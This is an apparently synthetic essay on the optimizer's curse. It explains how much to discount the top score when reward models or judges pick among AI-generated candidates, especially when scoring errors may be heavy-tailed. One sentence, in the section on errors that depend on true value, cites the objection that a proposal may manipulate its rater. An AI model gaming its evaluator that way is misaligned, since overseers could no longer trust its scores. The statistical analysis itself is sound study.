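# Discounting the scores of AI-generated candidates when the size of extreme scoring errors is unknown

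## Why the best-scoring candidate is usually overrated

Best-of-n selection is a way to get a good result from a system whose results vary in quality. The system generates n candidates, such as answers, programs, plans or research ideas. A model scores each one, and the chooser keeps the one with the highest score. With language models, the scorer is often a reward model, which is trained to score another model's outputs. Tools that automatically improve AI systems use the same step. Prompt optimizers rewrite a system's instructions, and program searches rewrite code. As Hu and Tang (2026) explain in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, both score a proposed change on a finite set of tasks and keep it if it beats what it would replace.

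The top candidate's score is usually too high, even when the scorer is right on average, because picking the highest score favours candidates whose errors happened to be large and positive. Anyone who plans to rely on that candidate, pay for it or replace an existing solution with it should therefore lower its score first. How much to lower it depends on how often the scorer makes very large errors, which the person choosing rarely knows.

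### The score model

For every candidate,

score = true value + scoring error.

A candidate's true value is how good it is by the standard the chooser cares about. For a generated program, the true value might be the share of users' cases it handles correctly, while the score is its pass rate on fifty tests. The scoring error is the difference between them, which can come from luck in which tests came up, a flaw in the judge, or a style of answer that the judge overrates.

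Much of the literature calls this error "noise", which can mislead because some of the error persists across repeated judgments. For example, if a judge always overrates confident prose, asking it again does not help. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates the persistent part of an error from the part that changes with each judgment, but uses the variance of the total error to calculate how far the winner's score exceeds its true value. We follow the same convention here. Until stated otherwise, we assume that errors average zero and are independent of one another and of the true values.

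### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), a paper on decision analysis. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints their basic example. Three candidates each have a true value of 0, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is unbiased on its own, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks the top-scoring candidate and trusts its score overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

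More candidates make it worse, at a diminishing rate:

| Candidates, all truly worth 0 | Average score of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

A common shortcut for the right-hand column is √(2 ln n). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on best-of-n with reward models, gives this formula as an upper bound, and it should be used only as one. For four candidates it gives 1.67, while the actual value is 1.03. For a hundred it gives 3.03, while the actual value is 2.51.

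The curse holds for any error distribution with mean zero, not just the normal distribution. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Call the truly best candidate b, and define a candidate's error as its score minus its true value. The winner's score is at least as high as b's, because it won, and its true value is at most b's, because b is the best. So the winner's error is at least as large as b's. b's error averages zero, because b is the same candidate whatever the scores turn out to be. The winner's error therefore averages zero or more, and its average is above zero whenever an inferior candidate could win. The proof gives only the direction of the average error, and its size depends on the distributions.

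Disappointment, the gap between the winner's score and its true value, is largest when all candidates have the same true value. When the candidates differ, the best one tends to win on merit and luck matters less. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three candidates with evenly spaced true values, but an error in their simulation understated the disappointment. Their *Correction to* the paper (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raises the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for true values of −1, 0 and 1, and from 0.05 to 0.21 for −2, 0 and 2. The average of 0.85 for equal candidates is unchanged, as are the chances of picking the best candidate in the two spaced cases, 73% and 92%. A reader who relies on the old figures, which still circulate in sources such as Ben-Haim's notes, will wrongly conclude that modest differences between candidates remove most of the disappointment.

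Selecting the best-scoring candidate adds no bias when all candidates share the same error. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good candidates whose scores are equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, so the winner's score is too high on average. If the errors always move together, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, and selection adds no bias. The winner's score still includes the shared error, though. If a judge overrates every candidate by ten points, the same candidate wins, but with a score that is ten points too high.

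### The discount when everything is normal

To estimate a candidate's true value from its score, the chooser needs a prior, which is the distribution of true values to expect before seeing any scores. Suppose the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and the scoring error is normal with mean 0 and variance σ². The chooser wants the average true value v of candidates with score s.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior density at v by the density of the error that would turn v into s, which is s − v. For normal distributions the product is proportional to

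exp[ −(v − m)² / 2τ² − (s − v)² / 2σ² ].

The exponent is quadratic in v, so the result is again a normal distribution, and its mean lies at the peak. Setting the slope of the exponent to zero gives (v − m)/τ² = (s − v)/σ². Solving for v gives the posterior mean:

posterior mean = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (score − prior mean).

Statisticians call this move toward the prior mean "shrinkage." The fraction in brackets is the reliability of the score, which Arbuzov defines as the share of the score's variance that comes from true quality. The discount is the score minus the posterior mean.

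Suppose a judge scores proposals whose true values have mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the scoring errors also have standard deviation 10. Because the two variances are equal, the posterior mean keeps half of a score's excess over 50. A proposal that scores 86 therefore has a posterior mean of 68, a discount of 18 points. If the errors had a standard deviation of 20, their variance would be four times that of the true values, and the posterior mean would keep only a fifth of the excess, or about 57 for the same score. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) reports a case with the same four-to-one ratio from the statistician Stephen Senn, who compares a set of drug compounds and credits the best-looking one with a fifth of its measured effect.

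When candidates differ, the formula implies that the winner's score exceeds its true value by an average of σ × √(1 − reliability) × the entry for n in the table above. For a hundred proposals in the equal-variance example, that is 10 × 0.71 × 2.51, or about 18 points.

Hu and Tang tested this arithmetic on AI-written candidates. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions four versions at a time, and the researchers also scored the versions on 600 tasks not used in the selection. They split those tasks into a small set for picking the best version and a remainder for measuring its true quality. With 16 tasks for picking, the winner's real advantage over its group's average was between 1% and 51% of its apparent advantage, depending on the setting. Shrinking the apparent advantage by a reliability estimated from the run's own logs brought the winners' average to within 0.6 points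 of the truth, compared with 5.0 points without shrinkage. The normal formula did less well where some rewrites were catastrophically bad, which gave the true effects a heavy tail, and it overestimated the scores' reliability there.

### Why n needs no penalty of its own

A winner picked from a thousand candidates needs a larger discount, on average, than a winner picked from ten. The formula already applies one, because the winning score tends to be higher. In the points example, the average winner's discount is about 11 points with ten candidates, 18 with a hundred and 23 with a thousand. A proposal that scores 86 has a posterior mean of 68 in all three cases, so a further deduction for the number of candidates would correct for the same luck twice.

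The posterior mean needs no separate correction for selection because it already uses the score. The scores determine which candidate wins, so a chooser who has seen all of them learns nothing more about a candidate's true value from hearing that it came first. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's 1994 conclusion that "no further adjustment for selection is required". *Demystifying the Bias from Selective Inference* (2016) defines selection bias as the change in a winner's posterior mean once the analyst takes its victory into account, which is zero if the analyst has already conditioned on all the data.

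*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* also shows that choosing the candidate with the highest posterior mean gives zero surprise on average, because the posterior mean is by definition the candidate's expected true value given the scores. This holds for every set of scores and therefore overall. Choosing this way also yields an average true value at least as high as any other way of choosing from the same scores, including taking the highest raw score.

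All of this holds only if the prior and the error distribution are right. The proof averages over true values drawn from the chooser's own prior, but the actual values may be distributed differently. Suppose the chooser in the points example believes that true values have a standard deviation of 20 when it is really 10. The formula then keeps 80% of the excess instead of half, and the 86 becomes 79 when it should become 68. Most of the curse returns, even though the calculation is correct. At the extreme, a very flat prior removes the shrinkage and leaves the chooser with the raw scores.

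Other candidates' scores can also matter legitimately when the chooser has to learn the prior from them, because each posterior mean then depends on how many other candidates there are and how they scored. Senn found this for compounds in one class, but even there, knowing that a compound had won added no information.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), which deals with product experiments, distinguishes an analyst who works from all the experiments from one who sees only those that passed the launch criteria. The second analyst needs to model the filter because the other results are missing. So does a team that keeps records only of its past winners and takes its prior from them.

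### When the discount changes the choice

Discounting the scores often changes only how good we expect the candidates to be. If every candidate's score has the same kind of error and the posterior mean rises with the score, shrinkage pulls all the estimates toward the prior mean without changing their order, so the top-scoring candidate is still the best bet. Andrew Gelman's blog post *The optimizer's curse* points out that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of value and doesn't imply a bad decision. Smith and Winkler's example of three equal candidates is an extreme case, because no choice among them can be a mistake, yet the disappointment is at its largest.

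*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) makes the same distinction for randomized experiments. Regret, the loss from failing to pick the truly best option, depends only on which option the decision-maker picks, not on its estimated value. Someone who must take one of n candidates, at no further cost, loses nothing by skipping the discount.

There are four situations where that is not so.

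- **There is an outside option.** Suppose the chooser already has a plan whose true value is known to be 70. The new proposal's score of 86 looks like a gain of 16 points. Its posterior mean of 68 implies a loss of 2, so the existing plan should stay.
- **The winner brings a further cost.** If doing nothing is worth 50 and adopting the proposal costs the equivalent of 20 points, the raw gain of 36 covers the cost and the expected gain of 18 does not.
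- **Scores differ in reliability.** A score of 70 with an error standard deviation of 5 has a posterior mean of 66, which beats the 57 of a proposal that scored 86 with an error standard deviation of 20.
- **The posterior mean falls at extreme scores.** This can happen when very high scores are mostly the product of very large errors, and then the top-scoring candidate may not be the best bet even among candidates scored in the same way.

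Hu and Tang give a rule for the common case in which the alternative to a proposed change is keeping the current version. Let μ be the average true gain of a proposed change, s² the variance of true gains and e² the error variance of the measured gain. With independent normal errors, the expected gain is positive only if the measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². If the average proposal makes things 2 points worse, and the standard deviation is 2 for true gains and 6 for errors, the measured gain must exceed 2 × 36/4 = 18 points. Someone who accepted any positive measured gain would adopt mostly harmful changes.

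Berman and colleagues warn that in these comparisons with a default, common bias corrections, such as those that resample the data, make the estimate more variable. The decision-maker may then be unable to tell whether the challenger is better. Shrinkage toward a known prior mean does not make the estimate more variable, because it multiplies the score's excess over that mean by a number below one. But it requires a prior and an error distribution, and Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking, "where do you get these pdf's?" (probability density functions).

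### Light and heavy tails

The hard part of the error distribution is its tail, meaning the probabilities of extreme values. A tail is light if those probabilities fall at least exponentially fast as the errors get larger, and heavy if they fall more slowly. Three standard distributions, all scaled here to a standard deviation of 1, span the range from light to heavy tails.

The normal distribution has a very light tail because its density falls as exp(−x²/2). The Laplace distribution, shaped like two exponential curves back to back, has density proportional to exp(−√2·|x|), which puts it at the edge of the light-tailed group. Student's t-distribution has a heavy tail, where the probability of an error larger than x falls as a power of x far from the centre. That power is the tail index, and for Student's t it equals the degrees-of-freedom parameter. With an index of 3, an extreme error twice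 as large is only about eight times rarer.

| Error distribution | Chance of an error above +2 standard deviations | Chance of an error above +6 standard deviations | Chance of at least one error above +6 among 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| Laplace | 3.0% | 1 in 9,700 | 10% |
| Student's t, tail index 5 | 2.5% | 1 in 3,500 | 25% |
| Student's t, tail index 3 | 2.0% | 1 in 1,050 | 61% |

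The distributions are almost impossible to tell apart at 2 standard deviations, where the one with the heaviest tail has the fewest errors. Someone who checked fifty candidates would expect to find one or two errors of that size under any of them. At 6 standard deviations, the error rates differ by a factor of almost a million, and selecting the top scorer from a large pool favors candidates with errors of that size.

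Suppose one proposal in a pool of a thousand scores 110, six standard deviations above the prior mean. The normal formula keeps half of the excess over the mean and estimates the proposal's true value at 80. This assumes that an error of 60 points practically never happens. But if the scorer's errors follow the bottom row of the table, a pool of that size is more likely than not to contain an error that large. Someone choosing a proposal who has seen only ordinary errors can't tell which row applies, but still has to decide how much to discount the score.

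## How the right discount depends on the tail of the scoring error

If the chooser knows exactly how often the scorer makes errors of each size, Bayes' rule gives the posterior mean for any error distribution, not just the normal one. The table below shows the posterior means for the proposals in the points example, whose true values are normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10. All four error distributions have a standard deviation of 10, so the columns differ only in the shape of the error distribution.

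| Score | Posterior mean, normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, tail index 5 | Student's t error, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 55 | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| 70 | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| 80 | 65 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
| 86 | 68 | 64 | 65 | 65 |
| 90 | 70 | 64 | 65 | 63 |
| 110 | 80 | 64 | 61 | 58 |
| 150 | 100 | 64 | 56 | 54 |

Up to a score of 80, the discounts in the columns differ by no more than about two points. At 70, the heaviest tail gives the smallest discount, because a distribution with a few enormous errors can only have a standard deviation of 10 if most of its errors are small. At 110, the right discount ranges from 30 to 52 points, depending on the tail.

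With a tail index of 3, the posterior mean peaks at about 65, for scores near 81, and declines at higher scores. Someone who already has a plan worth 62 should replace it with a proposal that scores 80, but not with one that scores 110.

### Where the three patterns come from

The derivations are simplest with a standard normal prior, so true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

**Normal error.** The earlier formula reduces to s/(1 + σ²), a fixed fraction of the score however high it goes.

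**Laplace error.** The error density is proportional to exp(−|x|/b), where b is the scale, and the error variance is 2b². For true values below the score, the product of prior and error density is proportional to

exp[ −v²/2 − (s − v)/b ] = exp(−s/b) × exp[ −v²/2 + v/b ].

The score appears only in the factor exp(−s/b), which is the same for every v and therefore cancels. The remaining factor has the shape of a normal density with mean 1/b. True values above the score matter less as the score rises, so the posterior mean levels off at 1/b. With an error variance of 1, b = 0.71 and the posterior mean levels off at 1.41, which is 64 in the points example. Once the posterior mean has leveled off, each extra point of score adds a full point to the discount.

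**Student's t error.** With tail index ν, the density of a large error is roughly proportional to 1/error^(ν + 1). When the score s is far above any plausible true value, a candidate with true value v needs a slightly smaller error to reach it than a candidate with true value 0, so the score is more likely by a factor of about 1 + (ν + 1)v/s. Averaging v over the prior with these weights gives a posterior mean of about (ν + 1)/s, which shrinks toward the prior mean of 0 as the score grows. In points, the posterior mean exceeds 50 by about (ν + 1) × 100 divided by the score's excess over 50. For a score of 150 and a tail index of 3, this is 4 points, in line with the table.

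### A great candidate or a large error

An extreme score can mean that the candidate is excellent or that the scoring error is large. The posterior mean of the candidate's quality depends on which explanation becomes improbable faster as the score rises.

Under the standard normal prior, a true value of 0 is 1.6 times as likely as a true value of 1, which is 4.5 times as likely as 2, which is 12 times as likely as 3. Each step up reduces the likelihood by a larger factor, and the same is true of normal errors. A score of 6 therefore most likely comes from a true value of 3 and an error of 3, a combination about 8,100 times as likely as a true value of 0 and an error of 6.

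Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate, by a factor of 4.1 for each additional unit. A higher score is best explained by a higher true value up to 1.41, where true values start to become rarer faster than errors do. Any part of the score above 1.41 is best explained by error. For Student's t errors with index 3, an error of 6 is half as likely as an error of 5, but an error of 20 is more than four-fifths as likely as an error of 19. Once an error is that large, increasing it further barely lowers its likelihood, so the score contains very little information about the candidate.

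### The general result for bounded true values

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a theorem. They assume that true values lie between fixed limits and that the error is independent of them. The theorem depends on the error's hazard slope, the rate at which the logarithm of its density falls as the error grows. For an error of size x, the slope is x/σ² if the error is normal, 1/b if it is Laplace, and roughly (ν + 1)/x if it follows a Student's t distribution.

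Let λ be the value that the slope approaches for very large errors. As the score rises, the posterior mean approaches

E[V·exp(λV)] / E[exp(λV)],

where V is a true value drawn from the prior. This is the mean of a "tilted" prior, in which each true value v has its probability multiplied by exp(λv) and rescaled.

- If λ is infinite, as with normal errors, all the weight goes to the highest possible true value.
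- If λ is positive and finite, as with Laplace and logistic errors, the posterior mean levels off between the prior mean and the maximum.
- If λ is zero, there is no tilt and the posterior mean returns to the prior mean. Student's t, Pareto and log-normal errors all belong here, as does any mixture with such a component.

Suppose 30% of generated programs are correct (true value 1), the rest are incorrect (true value 0), and the scoring error has a standard deviation of 1. Because the true value is either 0 or 1, its posterior mean is the probability that the program is correct given its score.

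| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error, tail index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 56% | 64% | 75% |
| 4 | 93% | 64% | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 64% | 39% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 64% | 31% |

With Laplace errors, every score above 1 gives the same 64%. With Student's t errors, a score of about 1.6 is the strongest evidence in a program's favor, and a score of 100 is almost no evidence.

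Gui and colleagues also show that a higher score never lowers the posterior mean, whatever the prior, if and only if the logarithm of the error density is concave, meaning that the density's hazard slope never decreases. Normal, Laplace and logistic errors meet this condition. For any other error distribution, there is some pair of possible true values for which a higher score lowers the posterior mean at some scores.

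For Student's t errors with ν degrees of freedom, their analysis also shows that the posterior mean must have begun to fall by the time the score exceeds the highest possible true value by √(ν − 2) standard deviations of the error. When ν = 3, this is one standard deviation. If no proposal could truly be worth more than 80 and the errors have a standard deviation of 10, then above 90 a higher score means a lower expected true value.

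### An old result about conflicting evidence

Statisticians know this problem as a conflict between the prior and the data. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2016) traces the idea that heavy tails can resolve it to Bruno de Finetti in 1961 and Dennis Lindley in 1968. Philip Dawid in 1973 and Anthony O'Hagan in 1979 studied location models, in which an observation, like a score, is an unknown quantity plus an error. Dawid worked out when the posterior ignores an outlying observation. One requirement is that the prior's tail is not too heavy, since a heavy-tailed prior would make the outlier believable.

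O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review fifty years of this work. They criticise normal models for always producing a compromise, even one that contradicts both sources of information. An example is the normal estimate of 80 for the proposal that scores 110, which requires the true value and the error each to be three standard deviations above their means. As the conflict grows, heavy-tailed models usually resolve it in favour of one source and partly or wholly reject the other.

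The proofs in the review cover the case here, with one score for one unknown true value, but don't extend to models as complex as those statisticians routinely use. In this case, a return to the prior mean is standard Bayesian behaviour and needs no special rule for suspicious scores.

### When true values have heavy tails too

So far the true values have been normally distributed or bounded, which limits how good a candidate can plausibly be. Some pools contain rare candidates that are far better than the rest, and in those pools a large error is no longer the obvious explanation for an extreme score.

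The simplest case is when the true value's deviation from the prior mean has the same distribution as the error. Call the deviation D and the error X, and suppose they are independent. Their sum is the score's excess over the prior mean, which we can call t. Swapping D and X changes neither their joint distribution nor their sum, so they must have the same average given t:

E[D | D + X = t] = E[X | D + X = t].

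The two averages add up to t, so each is t/2. The posterior mean therefore keeps exactly half of the excess, for any distribution with a finite mean. If both true values and errors follow a Student's t-distribution with index 3, the proposal that scores 110 has a posterior mean of 80, the same as when both are normal.

The posterior mean is 80 in both cases, but the true value is probably close to 80 only if the distributions are normal. If they are heavy-tailed, the true value is probably close to either 50 or 110, with even odds, and a value of 80 is about seven times less likely than either. A further check on the proposal is much more useful in the heavy-tailed case, because it is likely to show whether the proposal is ordinary or outstanding.

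The right discount at extreme scores therefore depends on whether the error or the true value has the heavier tail. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) study this question in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, with AI-written research plans in mind. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. They model selection as keeping only candidates whose scores exceed a cutoff, and ask how the average true value of those candidates changes as the cutoff rises.

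Their appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, proves that selection eventually yields no gain at all under two conditions, given independence:

1. The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. Log-normal and power-law errors qualify.
2. The true value has a lighter tail than the error by more than a linear factor. That is, the chance of an extreme error divided by the chance of an equally extreme true value grows faster than the size of the extreme.

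The gain from selecting higher scores disappears only if the error tail is heavier than the tail of true values by a more than linear factor. Suppose both tails are power laws, with index 5 for true values and index 3 for errors. The chance that an extreme score t comes from an excellent candidate falls roughly as 1/t². Such a candidate would be worth about t, so its contribution to the posterior mean falls as 1/t and the gain disappears. If the true values have index 3.5 instead, the chance falls only as 1/√t and the contribution grows as √t. The chooser then discounts almost the entire score but still gains by selecting higher scores.

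The appendix also proves a converse. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of the selected candidates grows without limit, however heavy or light the tail of true values is. Thomas and Kwa conclude that a chooser who doesn't know how heavy that tail is should look for a scorer whose errors have a light tail.

### Online experiments, where large estimates need little discount

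In website experiments, the true values are heavy-tailed and the errors are nearly normal, the reverse of the Student's t columns above. In an A/B test, a company shows a change to a random group of users and compares them with users who see the old version. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) analysed about 1,500 such experiments on Microsoft's Bing search engine in *A/B Testing*, an early draft of their 2020 article *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*. They estimated a tail index between 1 and 2 for the true effects, which implies infinite variance. The errors are close to normal because each estimate compares averages over millions of users.

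A practical guide by the same group, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, works out the consequences for a typical Bing experiment. The prior has an index of 1.31, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.0224 percentage points. The guide gives the smallest estimate that justifies a change at various implementation costs. At that threshold the posterior mean equals the cost, so the figures also show how much of each estimate survives:

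| Estimated gain (percentage points) | Posterior mean, heavy-tailed prior | Posterior mean, normal prior with matching mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.054 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 0.081 | 0.050 | 0.031 |

The heavy-tailed prior keeps 19% of the smaller estimate and 62% of the larger one. The normal prior keeps slightly under 40% of both, so it discounts the ordinary result too little and the outstanding one too much.

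Tweedie's formula explains the pattern. When errors are normal, the discount equals the error variance multiplied by the rate at which the logarithm of the density of scores falls. Under a normal prior, this rate and the discount both increase in proportion to the score's distance from the prior mean. Under a heavy-tailed prior, the rate eventually falls toward zero. For a Bing estimate of 0.2 percentage points, the formula gives a discount of only about 3%.

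Azevedo and colleagues cite similar evidence of heavy-tailed effects from Facebook and eBay. *Better Priors for Bayesian Analysis of A/B Testing* (dpananos, 2026), a more recent practitioner's account, also criticizes a lighter-tailed prior. That prior implies that one experiment in a hundred should change the outcome by more than 20%, but such results occur more often, and sampling error doesn't fully explain them.

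Bing can apply small discounts to its outliers because averaging over millions of users gives the errors a light tail. A single judgment by a reward model isn't averaged this way, so its errors may have a heavy tail. If that tail is as heavy as that of the true values, the best case is the even split derived above. The possibility that a few AI-generated candidates are brilliant is therefore not enough to justify discounting their scores as little as Bing does.

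### When the error depends on the true value

These results all assume that the error is independent of the true value. Thomas and Kwa doubt that this holds for research plans. More ambitious plans probably vary more in value and are also harder to judge, although some excellent work, such as a formal proof, is easy to check. One reviewer of their post raised the stronger objection that a measure may track true value in ordinary cases but not elsewhere, for example when a proposal manipulates the person rating it, and that such errors don't behave like independent noise.

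Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out two cases without independence. In the first, true value and error are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c. The share of an extreme score's excess that the chooser should keep is

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 20 and scoring errors have a standard deviation of 10. If the two are independent, the expected share of a candidate's lead over the average score that reflects true value is 80%. If the scorer tends to overrate good candidates, with a correlation of 0.5 between value and error, the share falls to 71%. If the scorer tends to overrate poor candidates and underrate good ones, with a correlation of −0.5, the share is 100% and no discount is needed, because a candidate must be very good to score highly despite being underrated.

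That reassuring result depends on the paper's assumption that true values vary more than errors. If true values instead have a standard deviation of 10 and errors have a standard deviation of 20, with a correlation of −0.75, the formula gives −25%. A proposal that scores 86 then has an expected true value of 41, below the average of 50, because a high score is mostly a sign of the kind of candidate that the scorer overrates.

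Heavy-tailed errors can do more damage. Thomas and Kwa show in an appendix that when errors are independent of true value, candidates selected for scoring above a cutoff are never worse on average than a random pick. They also construct a case where the selected candidates are worse, even though the errors average zero at every true value. Gui and colleagues find the same failure with normal errors whose spread is largest for poor candidates.

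The failure is easy to calculate in Majka and El-Mhamdi's second case, where true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and a minimum of 0. The errors have a power-law tail, and the largest ones tend to occur on the worst candidates. If the smallest possible error is 1 and the tail index is k, candidates scoring above a high cutoff m have an average true value of about 1/mᵏ. With a cutoff of 10 and an index of 2, that average is about 0.01, compared with 1 for a random pick.

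In this example, a lighter error tail with an index of 3 lowers the average to 0.001, because larger errors are rarer and only an even poorer candidate is likely to receive one. The example is artificial, but it shows that the chooser needs to know which candidates the large errors fall on, as well as the tail index, to set the discount.

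## What to do when the tail is unknown

A chooser who doesn't know the shape of the error distribution can still calculate a posterior mean by averaging over the plausible shapes:

1. List the error distributions that seem plausible.
2. Give each one a credence, meaning the probability that it is the right one, before looking at the score.
3. For each distribution, calculate the candidate's posterior mean and the probability density of the observed score.
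4. Multiply each credence by that density, then rescale the products so that they add up to 1. These are the updated credences.
5. Average the posterior means, using the updated credences as weights.

In one line,

posterior mean = Σ (credence × density of the score × posterior mean under that shape) / Σ (credence × density of the score).

Step 4 is easy to forget, and it matters most for extreme scores, which are far more probable under some distributions than others.

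### A worked example

In this example, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The chooser assigns 95% probability to a normal scoring error with standard deviation 1, and 5% to a Student's t error with tail index 3, scaled to the same standard deviation. The scaled t error has density 2/[π(1 + x²)²]. In the points example, the average is 50 and each unit is 10 points, so a score of 4 is 90 points and a score of 8 is 130.

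For a score of 6, the posterior mean is 3.00 if the error is normal and 0.77 if it is Student's t. The density of the score is 0.0000348 under the normal error and 0.000634 under Student's t, which is 18 times as high. Multiplying by the credences gives 0.0000331 and 0.0000317, so the two error distributions are now almost equally credible. The average of 3.00 and 0.77, weighted by these products, is 1.91.

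| Score | Posterior mean, normal error | Posterior mean, Student's t error | Heavy-tail credence after seeing the score | Mixture, starting from 5% | Mixture, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.24 | 4% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.34 | 5% | 1.97 | 1.99 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 1.00 | 13% | 2.31 | 2.46 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 0.77 | 49% | 1.91 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.54 | 99.7% | 0.55 | 0.60 |

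A candidate that scores 4 is a much better choice than one that scores 8. Someone who skipped step 4 and weighted by the original credences would value the higher-scoring candidate at 3.83 and pick it.

The small credence in a heavy tail barely changes the estimates for moderate scores. At a score of 2, it raises the estimate slightly, because a heavy-tailed error is usually smaller than a normal error with the same variance. As scores rise above about 5, the estimate falls quickly toward the prior mean.

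The result is not very sensitive to the starting credence. The two shapes become equally credible at a score of about 6.0 if the starting credence is 5%, 6.7 if it is 1%, 7.5 if it is 0.1%, and a little over 9 if it is one in a million. The density of a normal error falls so fast that a slightly higher score makes up for a much lower starting credence. At a score of 8, any starting credence between 1% and 10% gives a posterior mean between 0.54 and 0.60. The choice of starting credence matters mainly for scores around 6, where the same range gives posterior means from 1.50 to 2.65. No score can raise a starting credence of exactly zero.

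The choice of alternative matters more for moderate scores. Suppose the chooser replaces the Student's t with a normal error whose standard deviation is 3, again with 5% credence. The posterior mean for a score of 4 drops from 1.97 to 1.41, because this alternative makes errors generally larger. For a score of 8, the posterior mean is 0.80. At higher scores it rises again, by a tenth of a unit per unit of score, since both error distributions now have light tails.

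Each estimate in the table also uses only one candidate's score. If all of the scorer's errors have the same tail, each score is also evidence about the errors in the others. For example, a candidate scoring 4 has an estimate of 1.97 and one scoring 6 has an estimate of 1.91 when each is considered separately. If both are considered together, the 6 raises the credence that the tail is heavy for both candidates. The estimates become 1.69 for the 4 and 1.94 for the 6, which reverses their order. A large pool of scores can change the credence much more.

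Some analysts prefer to test whether the errors look normal and then commit to one model. *The exact amount of t-ness that the normal model can tolerate* (2026) compares several ways to choose or compromise between a normal and a t model. Two smooth compromises did almost as well as the t model when the data were clearly not normal, and considerably better when the data were close to normal.

### Why doubt about the spread produces a heavy tail

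A chooser may be sure that errors are normal but unsure how large they are. That doubt can produce a heavy tail by itself. Let w be the precision of the error, which is 1 divided by its variance, and suppose w follows a gamma distribution with density proportional to w^(ν/2 − 1) × exp(−νw/2). Averaging the normal density over w gives

∫ √w · exp(−wx²/2) · w^(ν/2 − 1) · exp(−νw/2) dw, which is proportional to (ν + x²)^(−(ν + 1)/2).

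This is the Student's t density with tail index ν. The heavy-tailed error in the worked example is equivalent to a normal error whose standard deviation varies from candidate to candidate. The standard deviation is typically about 0.65 but has a 3% chance of exceeding 2. This could describe a judge who scores most answers accurately and is nearly guessing on a few.

How heavy the error tail becomes depends on the chooser's beliefs about very large variances. Bhadra and colleagues restate a 1982 theorem by Barndorff-Nielsen and colleagues, which shows that the probability of large errors falls as a power if the probability of large variances does, and exponentially if that probability falls exponentially. An exponentially distributed variance gives exactly the Laplace distribution. A chooser who can put a firm upper limit on the variance gets a light tail, as in the example with a standard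 deviation of 3.

### When the true values may have a heavy tail

The reversal between scores of 4 and 8 depends on the normal prior, which makes a true value of 7 practically impossible. The next table keeps the 95% and 5% credences for the error but gives the true values the same heavy-tailed distribution as the alternative error, also with standard deviation 1.

| Score | Posterior mean, normal true values | Posterior mean, heavy-tailed true values |
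|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 1.91 | 5.04 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 7.15 |

The reversal disappears when true values are heavy-tailed. A candidate that scores 8 then has a posterior mean of 7.46 if the error is normal and, by the earlier symmetry argument, 4 if the error is heavy-tailed too. After that score, the credence in the heavy-tailed error is only 9%, because an exceptional candidate now explains the score as well as a large error does.

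The chooser may also be unsure about the tail of the true values. Suppose they assign a 1% probability to heavy-tailed true values and keep the 5% probability for heavy-tailed error. The posterior mean for a score of 8 is then 1.70 instead of 0.55, because the candidate has about a one in six chance of being exceptional. If both probabilities are 5%, the posterior mean is exactly 4.

Statisticians who recommend heavy-tailed priors are often worried that the prior is wrong, whereas someone who distrusts a scorer is worried about the data. Gagnon (2023), in *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression*, uses these priors so that the data prevail when the two conflict, and states that this assumes the data can be trusted. If a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors, the same prior would pass those errors straight into the estimate.

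### Choosing without credences

Choosers who will not put a number on the heavy tail can use robust Bayesian methods, which work with a set of prior distributions instead of one. *Gamma-Minimax Wavelet Shrinkage with Three-Point Priors* (2022) defines the best-known version, gamma-minimax, as the rule with the smallest average loss under the least favourable prior in the set. This is ordinary Bayesian choice when the set contains one prior, and minimax, which guards against the worst case however unlikely, when it contains every possible prior. *Adversarial Meta-Learning of Gamma-Minimax Estimators That Leverage Prior Knowledge* (2020) specifies the set by limits on averages or probabilities. For example, a chooser might put the chance of an error above 30 points between 0.1% and 1%.

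The answer depends heavily on how the chooser measures the worst case. Suppose the only candidates are the ones that scored 4 and 8, the error follows either a normal or a Student's t distribution, and the chooser has no credences about which.

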